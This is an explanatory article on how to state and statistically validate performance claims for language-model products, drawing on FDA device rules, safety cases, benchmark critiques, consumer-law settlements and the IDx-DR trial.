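# Validating performance claims for language models: what medical-device and safety-case practice can and cannot supply

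## What validation means and what language models change

Validating a performance claim means showing, with objective evidence, that a product does what its maker says it does for a stated use. A performance claim describes how well a named system does a named job, for named users, under stated conditions. For example, a maker might claim that a blood-glucose meter reads within 15% of the laboratory value when people with diabetes use it at home. Two professions have developed methods for supporting such claims. Medical-device regulators require makers to validate their designs, and engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

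Medical-device and safety-case methods were developed mostly for products with limited inputs and repeatable outputs. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any text, generates its answers partly at random, and can answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Companies now build these models into products where a wrong answer can injure someone, and the older methods only partly fit such products.

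### Verification and validation

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), whose wording governed American device makers until February 2026, defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". It defines validation as confirmation that a product can consistently meet the requirements "for a specific intended use". The definitions are similar, but verification takes its requirements from the maker's specification, while validation takes them from the people who will use the product and the job they need it to do.

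A library orders a wheelchair ramp that is 1.2 metres wide, with a slope of one in twelve and a non-slip surface. An inspector confirms that the ramp meets all three requirements, so it passes verification. But the door at the top opens outwards over a landing too short for a wheelchair user to back up on. People in wheelchairs still cannot get into the library, so the ramp fails validation. Conversely, a ramp three centimetres narrower than ordered would fail verification even if every visitor got in without trouble.

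The library skipped the step that the old American rules called design validation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defined it as showing that "device specifications conform with user needs and intended use(s)", so it checked the specification itself rather than whether the factory had followed it. The code's section on design controls required makers to test early production units, or their equivalents, under actual or simulated conditions of use. Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, its power over design in 1990 because, according to the inspection manual that the FDA now uses, faulty design lay behind a significant proportion of device recalls.

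The wording changed on 2 February 2026, when the rule now in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) took effect. The rule takes its definitions from ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, and ISO 9000, a general quality standard. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in an online technical dictionary, gives the ISO 9000 definition of validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". FDA dropped its separate definition of design validation because, according to its *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), other terms in the standards, including "validation", already cover the idea.

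The old definition required a product to be able to meet its requirements *consistently*, but the ISO wording that replaced it omits that word. The omission matters little for a device that gives the same reading twice, and FDA's question-and-answer page *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) calls the old and new requirements "substantially similar". But consistency is a good part of what a buyer wants to know about a product that may answer the same question differently tomorrow.

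### Intended use

Intended use is the maker's statement of what a product is for, who it is for and in what setting it will be used. European and UK law use the term "intended purpose". The maker has to state it first because it determines which evidence is relevant.

Two products can use the same language model, and even identical software, but need different validation. In one, a clinic nurse reads the model's draft reply to a patient and corrects it before sending. In the other, patients type questions at night and act on what they read. Validation of the drafting tool has to show how well the nurse and the drafts work together, including how often a tired nurse misses an error. Validation of the night service has to show what happens when a frightened person without medical training believes the answer without question. Good results for the drafting tool are therefore little evidence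 of how well the night service works. Electropedia (2015), a superseded version of the dictionary entry, states in a note that a product with different intended uses may need more than one validation.

Intended use also affects how much a maker must show. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes three classes of device in American law, from low risk (class I) through moderate (class II) to high (class III), with heavier controls as risk rises. The design and development requirements of ISO 13485 apply to makers of all class II and III devices, and of class I devices automated with software. FDA has to know what a product is for before it can classify it. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, warned that this may be hard with generative AI, meaning models that produce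 new text, images or other content. The same general-purpose model could be used in one product that finds tumour tissue on a biopsy image and in another that chats about the pathology report. Users of a chatbot also choose the subject, so they can ask about chest pain even if the maker has labelled it for questions about diabetes medicines.

Before a class III device can be sold, FDA decides whether there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its intended use. The assessor of a safety case decides whether the developer's argument and evidence justify the claim that the system is acceptably safe where it will operate. A safety case need not show that the system is effective. An inert wristband sold as a migraine cure might have a sound safety case, but its maker would have no evidence of effectiveness to give a regulator.

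### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. If *c* stands for everything that precedes the answer, and *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ for the answer's tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

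P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The number of possible answers doubles with each point at which either of two continuations could follow, so an answer with twenty such points has 2²⁰ possible forms, about a million. Most of them may differ only in phrasing, but one word can change the dose. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "four" a probability of 0.05 after the words "you can take up to", about one in twenty patients whose answers include those words will read "four", and the rest of the answer will build on it.

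A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how randomly the software draws tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at *T* = 1 have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at *T* = 0.5, and as *T* nears zero the software draws the most likely token almost every time. A low temperature therefore makes an exact repeat of the input more likely to get the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong, and a patient who words the question differently can still get a different one.

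Everything in *c* can alter the probabilities. This includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product's maker places before the user's words, such as never to suggest a dose. It also includes any documents that a search step has fetched and the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies. A patient who mentioned a pregnancy ten messages ago should get a different answer because of it, but an error in the model's second reply can also carry over into its fifth.

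People who use a product use a deployed configuration, which is the model version together with its system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval, filters and tools. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also counts caching (storing earlier results) and routing (deciding where each request goes), and warns that a change to the configuration can make earlier evidence less relevant. The largest part is the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the product is built. The product's maker often does not control it, because it usually comes from another company, which may update it often. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT versions only months apart and found substantial differences in behaviour.

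### From two labels to open-ended answers

A program that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease can be among the simplest kinds of medical AI. It takes one image and returns one of two labels, "refer to a specialist" or "do not refer". To validate it, the maker collects images from the kind of clinic where the program will run, has specialists label them, and compares the program's labels with theirs. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images show disease, and that the program flags 180 of those and clears 720 of the 800 healthy ones. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased images it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy images it clears) are then both 90%. The full result is four counts, with 180 diseased images flagged and 20 missed, and 720 healthy images cleared and 80 wrongly flagged. A second run on the same images should give the same counts, since models of this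 older kind are, in FDA's phrase, "generally considered reproducible".

Now suppose the product answers patients' questions, and someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Below, "demand" means one occasion on which a user calls on the system to do its job.

| | Retinal-image classifier | Model that answers patients' questions |
|---|---|---|
| One demand | One image | One question, or a whole conversation |
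| Possible inputs | Retinal photographs | Almost any text, on any subject |
| Same input twice | Same label | Possibly a different answer |
| Harmless change to the input | Usually the same label | Sometimes a materially different answer |
| Right answer | One of two labels | Many acceptable answers, with room for dispute |
| Failure | Missed disease or false alarm | Error, omission, false reassurance or needless refusal, of varying severity |
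| Earlier demands | No effect on the next image | Earlier turns shape later answers |
| Product under test | A model and its image processing | A configuration with parts that a supplier may change |

Most of the problems in the right-hand column arise because language models produce random output, are sensitive to wording, and have an open-ended range of inputs and acceptable answers.

Random output changes what a single test result means. Zhao points out that in a conventional program that nobody alters, a design fault recurs whenever the same input and internal state recur. The assessor is unsure which inputs will occur, but one trial of an input is enough to show how the program handles it. When a language model samples its answers, one good answer to the ibuprofen question shows only that the model can answer it well, because the next patient who types the same words may get a different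 answer.

Language models' sensitivity to wording also limits how much one test can cover. A calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum, so a test of one covers the other. With a language model, a test that uses "ibuprofen" may not cover the same question with a brand name, and a test that uses a tidy sentence may not cover a hurried one. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of prompts, not their meaning, and found that the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by as much as 76 percentage points. This extreme result from a small 2023 model shows that the effect can be large but, as Zhao observes, not how often real users would encounter it.

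The range of questions and answers is open-ended. Nobody can list every question patients will ask, and the question about ibuprofen has no single correct reply. A good answer might be two sentences or ten, and it might ask which tablets the patient takes. A reply can be entirely true and still fail because it leaves out a warning about the kidneys. A refusal to answer may be prudent or useless, depending on what the maker said the product was for.

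The classifier has more of these problems than the table suggests. Zhao notes that specialists mislabel images, that changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice can flip the classifier's label, and that images acquired together are not independent evidence. So none of these problems is entirely new, but people validating a language model must now deal with all of them in the same product, often without an agreed set of correct answers.

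Multiple-choice questions make a language model easier to test because they provide fixed inputs with a single right answer to each, but patients do not supply a list of answers to choose from. Benchmarks, which are fixed test sets with a set method of scoring, often use such questions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) describes an experiment by Yao and colleagues with models that did well on MedQA, a set of questions drawn from the US medical licensing examination. The same models had significant difficulty with more complex clinical tasks modelled on the practical examinations that medical students sit. A high MedQA score can verify that a product meets a specification requiring that score, but validation requires evidence that the product meets patients' needs.

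FDA has acknowledged the misfit. In a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, the agency wrote that evaluation approaches for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative devices, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). FDA reasoned that these approaches rely on extensive testing across a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and that the range of both may now be too large for this to be practical. The argument is only half convincing, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A pollster who questions 1,000 people can learn about as much about a large country as about a small one. Sampling therefore remains possible even when there are too many inputs to test every case, or even every kind of case. The harder problem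 is that the maker of a new chatbot, unlike a pollster with some list of people to draw from, has no list of the questions its users will ask.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding and describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. It raises the possibility of testing a device's general competence, somewhat the way clinicians are examined. Under this approach, evaluators would test the final product as configured for use rather than the foundation model alone.

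Adrienne Lenz, a device-regulation adviser, doubts that the new vocabulary changes much. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the proposed stages "essentially describe verification and validation". Lenz's more serious complaint is that FDA's paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary, even though makers should derive their acceptance criteria from those requirements. Lenz thinks that question arguably ought to come before any discussion of risk or assessment methods.

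## How to state a performance claim that a test can refute

Lenz found that FDA's paper lacked a design requirement for a device whose outputs vary. Such a requirement can be a limit on how often the device fails. The claim "Our assistant gives accurate answers about bills" sets no such limit. If a tester finds forty wrong answers, the maker can reply that those customers asked unusual questions, that the errors were trivial, or that the company has since updated the model. A test can refute a claim only if the maker has ruled out those replies before the test begins.

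Zhao illustrates such a claim with hypothetical numbers for a billing-support service. The service reads a customer's account summary and the company's policy documents, answers questions about bills and recommends passing some cases to staff, but it cannot change accounts. Under Zhao's rule, the company accepts a version of the service only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of severe failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. This bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at that confidence level.

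### The parts of a claim

| Part | In the billing example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed configuration | One version of the service, with its model, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval, filters and routing | Testers may examine one product while customers use another |
| User population | Customers with a described mix of billing disputes | Nobody can tell which questions belong in the test |
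| Demand | One conversation about one billing dispute | The failure rate has no denominator |
| Failure criterion | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved | Two graders can count different numbers of failures in the same transcripts |
| Threshold | 2.5% | No result is bad enough to count against the claim |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided | A short run of good luck can pass the test |
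| Period of validity | Until a review date, or an earlier change to the service or its users | The maker can go on citing a result for a product it has since replaced |

Makers can easily get the configuration wrong, because the most convenient way to test a model is often not the way customers reach it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat pages that ordinary users see and through the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to call the model. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat pages. For one system on one benchmark, the gap was 19 points. The ranking of two systems also changed on a test of social bias, where GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3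 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost on the chat page, by 90.8% to 93.9%.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the chat pages and the API used the same models, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the software around them. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chat pages' system prompts to the API requests barely changed the average size of the accuracy gap, from 6.5 points to 6.4. An outside tester therefore cannot count on rebuilding a product from its published parts and should test the product itself.

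A claimed failure rate can change severalfold depending on whether a demand is one reply or a whole conversation. Suppose that a service fails on 2.5% of its replies, and that the failures are independent. Then about 22% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). A maker who advertises "97.5% accuracy" without saying whether it counts replies or conversations could be describing either a fairly good service or a poor one.

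The maker also has to decide how to count conversations that end without an answer. In Zhao's example, a conversation can end when the customer gets an adequate answer, is referred to staff, or gives up, or when it reaches a preset length limit. If referrals never counted as failures, a service that referred every dispute to staff would pass with a perfect score, because it would never give wrong advice, but it would help nobody. The company might therefore need a separate limit on needless referrals.

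Severity grades keep trivial errors from hiding serious ones or inflating the count. Suppose graders read 1,000 conversations and mark 80 as clumsily worded, 30 as unresolved and 12 as materially wrong, with no overlap. The failure rate is 12.2% if everything counts and 1.2% if only materially wrong advice does. Both figures are correct, and a maker free to choose between them after the test would probably advertise the smaller. Graders' mistakes also add to the uncertainty in either figure.

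Zhao illustrates the role of the confidence level with a test that estimates the rate of severe failures at 1.8% of conversations, with an upper bound of 2.9%. The company should not accept the service, because the upper bound is above 2.5% even though the estimate is below it. The result does not refute the claim that the true rate is below 2.5% either, since that would require even the lowest plausible rate to be above 2.5%. Zhao's rule counts an inconclusive result against the maker. Without such a rule, a small test would favour bad products, since a service that fails in one conversation in twenty has a 36% chance of completing twenty conversations without a failure.

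Statistics cannot determine what the threshold should be. For a company that handles 100,000 billing disputes a year, a 2.5% rate of serious failure would mean seriously failing 2,500 customers. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the errors do and how many of them staff catch in time.

The period of validity has to cover the measuring method as well as the service. Zhao points out that a change to the grading rules can alter the measured failure rate while the service stays the same. A maker should therefore record the versions of both the grading rules and the service, so that more lenient grading is not mistaken for an improvement in the service.

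### The operational profile

The user population enters the calculation through the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that a system will meet in use. If *p*(*d*) is the share of demands of kind *d*, and *f*(*d*) is the system's failure rate on that kind, the overall failure rate is

F = Σ *p*(*d*) × *f*(*d*)

where the sum runs over every kind of demand. The maker influences *f* by building a better system, but the users determine *p*. Two groups can use identical software and meet failures at different rates because one group more often asks for what the software does badly.

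Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, measured how much this can matter. They tested four models, all since superseded, on task sets that included BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which asks multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H.

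In one group of users, 80% of the questions might be like BoolQ and 20% like RACE-H, while another group might have the opposite mix. GPT-4o's expected score for the first group would be 0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 55.2% = 83.8%.

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |

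GPT-4o's failure rate rises from 16.2% to 37.7% between the two groups, even though the model is unchanged. Sonnet 4.5's rises only from 11.2% to 14.8%, because it does about equally well on both kinds of question. Both mixes are illustrative, as are those that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated because they had no records of real use.

GPT-4o's score of 55.2% may be a mistake. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers describe GPT-4o as the more reliable of the two on RACE-H, which contradicts their table. If the score is wrong, GPT-4o depends less on the mix than the calculation suggests. The formula holds either way, and any model with uneven abilities will show the same effect.

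A company with a product already on the market can estimate the profile from its records. Zhao warns that such records are incomplete, since privacy rules restrict what the company may keep, users choose when to leave feedback, and rare but serious requests may hardly appear. A company with a new product has no records and must assume a profile, perhaps based on a pilot study or the questions its human staff used to answer. A claim made before release therefore depends on a guess about the users. The company can state the guess in the claim, compare it with the first month's conversations, and recalculate if the guess was wrong.

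The profile also has to divide demands into narrow enough categories. A category such as "questions about late fees" hides any difference between customers who have missed one payment and those who have missed six.

### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

Much software testing does not use an operational profile. Testers who want to improve a product look for unusual and difficult inputs, because each failure reveals something to repair. Zhao calls this debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it will fail. Zhao compares debug testing to the work of a driving instructor, who makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to that of an examiner, who follows a set route to judge how the learner drives now.

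Counting faults is a poor way to estimate a failure rate. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. These faults came to light only because many customers were running the programs at once. Removing a hundred of them would prevent 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many.

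The same applies to the billing service. Testers might find 300 strange prompts that make it quote a wrong fee, but the service could still meet the 2.5% limit if customers almost never type anything like them. If the model misreads one common clause about late payment that matters in 4% of disputes, that fault alone would put the service over the limit.

A company can use one set of tests for both purposes if it corrects for how it chose the cases. Suppose disputes over cancellation fees make up 5% of real conversations, but testers suspect trouble there and devote 500 of their 1,000 test conversations to them. They find 50 severe failures among those 500 and 5 among the other 500. The raw failure rate is 5.5%, but weighting each group by its share of real use gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. The company must know the real shares to make this correction, and the correction cannot account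 for kinds of conversation that nobody tested.

A low failure rate in ordinary use does not show that a system is secure. An attacker who wants another customer's account details will use whatever prompt works, however rare it is among honest users, so a product still needs fault-finding tests after it has passed its acceptance test.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks are somewhere between the two kinds of testing. Benchmark designers often choose hard questions to separate strong models from weak ones, yet companies quote the scores as though they measured everyday performance. A typical score comes with a demand (one question) and a failure criterion (a wrong answer), but usually no user population, threshold or expiry date.

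Benchmarks can also fail to measure the ability they are named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 7.0% chose their questions entirely by random sampling, while 12.3% took all their material from whatever data were easiest to get. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

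One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics contest that bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that students can handle on paper. This makes the contest fairer to students, but a model's score on it does not predict how the model will do when the numbers are large and awkward, as they often are in an accountant's work.

The review by Bean and colleagues covered conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out many of the tests that AI companies write for themselves. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, the shortage of real tasks and random samples it found is too large for these disagreements to explain.

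Medical benchmarks have a similar problem. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of six leading models that interpret both images and text. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image the question was about. Their scores must therefore have come partly from clues in the text, so a radiologist could not take them as a measure of how well a model reads scans.

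Results after release support this. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 documented uses of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. Twenty-eight cases cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that people can mistake good results with AI help for lasting ability. A tutoring program might raise pupils' marks while they are using it but leave them no better at algebra a month later. To test a claim about learning, a school would have to examine the pupils again after taking the program away.

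Benchmark scores can still supply the *f*(*d*) in the formula above if the questions resemble the product's real demands, or if testers can sort the questions into kinds and weight each kind by its share of use. The maker then has to justify the match between the benchmark and the use.

### Accuracy claims in American consumer law

US consumer-protection officials have begun to ask what advertised accuracy figures mean. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patient records for hospital staff. According to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so it is hard to see how "critical" and "severe" differ.

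The quoted figures also have no unit. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe hallucinations. If the rate were per statement, and each summary contained 50 statements, the claim would allow about 2,700. A hospital could not have tested the claim without first asking the company what it had counted. Even then, graders would have to check hundreds of thousands of outputs to provide direct evidence for so low a rate.

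Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and that Pieces might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The two sides settled in September 2024. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must now disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Pieces can instead have a third-party auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces must also avoid misleading statements about accuracy and warn customers of harmful uses that it knows or reasonably could know about. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) says these duties continue through 2029.

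Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing, telling the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate. Under its disclosure terms, a hospital would learn what counts as a failure and how the rate is calculated, which is enough to start checking the figure. But the published terms do not require Pieces to test on a representative sample of patients or to state a confidence level.

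In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a deceptive-advertising case in which the operational profile was central. Workado sold a program for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from generative AI programs (Federal Register, 2025). According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing. The program may have worked well enough for a university, but Workado had advertised it to people who wanted to check blog posts.

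The FTC says the final order of August 2025 allows Workado to make claims about such a product's effectiveness only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. No regulator has fully defined what counts as such evidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), describes the standards as still in development and expects them to require information about both testing and training.

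Some cases about AI advertising concern whether a firm has the advertised capability at all, rather than its failure rate. In one such case, the FTC (2026) finalised orders in August 2026 requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on accuracy that goes well beyond advertised figures. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the statement warns companies they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). That objection applies less to cases like Workado's,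 where the FTC held a company to a figure it had chosen itself.

### Models with no single use

The maker of a billing assistant can describe its users, but a general-purpose model serves lawyers, schoolchildren and programmers at once. It has no single operational profile, so critics can fairly ask what its failure rate would refer to. Tobey and colleagues quote a medical summit's report that the number of jobs generative tools can do may "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". They add that uses change. European law treated general chatbots as an example of limited-risk AI before it emerged that many people were using them as therapists.

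The objection defeats any unqualified claim that a model "fails 3% of the time", but not claims about particular uses. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that a model's vendor may care about every domain, a programmer about coding, and a Python developer about coding in Python. Each can have a separate claim with its own profile and threshold. This is more work for the vendor, but the companies that build products on the model can do most of it, since they know what their products are for.

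A maker who cannot defend one exact mix of demands can claim that the failure rate stays below the threshold for every mix within a stated range. Zhao recommends such ranges when the frequencies are uncertain. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates on each kind of demand, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the reading scores above were exact, Sonnet 4.5 would fail on between 10% and 16% of questions whatever the mix of the two kinds, and a buyer could plan around that. GPT-4o would fail on between 9.1% and 44.8%, a range too wide to help most buyers.

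A range covers only the kinds of demand that somebody has tested. Neither reading set contains a message from a person in despair, so no mix of the two can support a claim about a chatbot that people use for therapy. The maker would have to test those conversations separately, or exclude them from the claim and keep them out of the product.

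## Sample sizes and confidence bounds in acceptance tests

A maker who has written a refutable claim must still decide how many conversations to test and how many failures to allow. Both numbers can be calculated if each conversation has the same probability of failure, independent of the others. The billing service, whose maker claims a severe-failure rate below 2.5% per conversation, illustrates the calculation.

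### The steps of the test

The tester starts with the null hypothesis that the claim is false, meaning that the true failure rate *p* is 2.5% or more. The tester then draws *n* conversations at random from the operational profile and counts the severe failures, *k*. If a service with a 2.5% failure rate would produce *k* or fewer severe failures at most 5% of the time, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and accepts the claim.

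The tester has to choose the sample size *n*, the largest acceptable failure count *k* and the failure criterion before seeing any results. A tester who sees the results first can usually find a reason to exclude the one conversation that would have made the product fail the test.

Accepting a service whose true failure rate is 2.5% or more is a type I error, and the 5% figure limits how often this happens. Rejecting a service that is good enough is a type II error. The test's power at a given true failure rate is the chance that a service with that rate passes. The FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) use a 5% limit on type I errors and power above 80% as example figures in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*.

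Customers suffer from type I errors and the company from type II errors, which become more likely as the sample shrinks.

### Calculating the upper bound

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures in *n* independent conversations is

P(at most *k* failures) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* conversations fail. The exact 95% upper confidence bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. At any higher failure rate, a result this good would be rarer still.

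When the tester sees no failures at all, only the first term of the sum remains, and the equation becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of clean conversations needed to support a limit of *p*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*p*.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Demands needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
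| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

These are minimum figures. One failure among the 299 demands raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester would have needed 473 demands to support the 1% limit.

### How many conversations to test

Suppose the company tests 667 conversations and finds 12 severe failures. The observed rate is 1.8%, the exact upper bound is about 2.9%, and the service fails the test. Both percentages match those in Zhao's billing example, which doesn't specify a sample size.

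The company was unlikely to pass, because a service with a true failure rate of 1.8% would pass such a test only about one time in four. With 667 conversations, the upper bound falls below 2.5% only if there are nine failures or fewer, and such a service would produce about 12 on average.

The sample size that gives 80% power is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

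where *p*₀ is the limit, *p*₁ is the true rate that the maker expects, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% error and 80% power. With *p*₀ = 0.025 and *p*₁ = 0.018, the answer is about 2,800. The table compares three plans for the 2.5% limit.

| Conversations tested | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2.5% | If it is 1.8% | If it is 1% |
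|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 0 | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| 667 | 9 | 3% | 24% | 86% |
| 2,800 | 56 | 5% | 81% | Over 99% |

Even with 2,800 conversations, the service has to do better in the test than the claim requires, because the 56 failures allowed are a rate of 2.0%. A service with a true rate of 2.2% meets the claim but would pass only about a quarter of the time. A maker can pass most easily by building a service much better than its claim, or by claiming less than it expects to achieve. The 119-conversation plan suits only a maker with a nearly faultless product. A service that fails once in 500 conversations would pass it 79% of the time.

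### The IDx-DR trial

Device makers already run tests of this kind. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial of IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. After the trial, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image, the first such authorisation for an AI system in any field of medicine.

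The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care practices. None had an earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote without seeing the program's answers. IDx, which made the program, paid for the trial. An outside firm locked the program and kept the data, so IDx could not alter the software or see results during the trial. Nobody analysed the results early.

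The trial would succeed only if the researchers could reject two null hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%, each with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. Requiring both protects patients, because a program with poor sensitivity can pass only through an error in the sensitivity test, however high its specificity. Assuming a true sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 82.5%, the researchers calculated that 149 people with the disease and 682 without it would give at least 85% power.

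In the end, 819 participants had results that the researchers could fully analyse, 198 of them with the disease.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Level to rule out (null hypothesis) | 75% | 77.5% |
| Level assumed in planning | 85% | 82.5% |

Both lower bounds are above the levels that the trial had to rule out, so it succeeded under its own plan. But the paper's abstract describes the program as exceeding goals of 85% and 82.5%. FDA's summary of the decision, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, also calls those two figures "performance thresholds". The sensitivity estimate exceeds 85%, but its lower bound is 81.8%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that IDx-DR catches more than three-quarters of cases, and much weaker evidence that it catches more than 85%.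 The program would have had to catch about 179 of the 198 cases to put the lower bound above 85%, and it caught 173.

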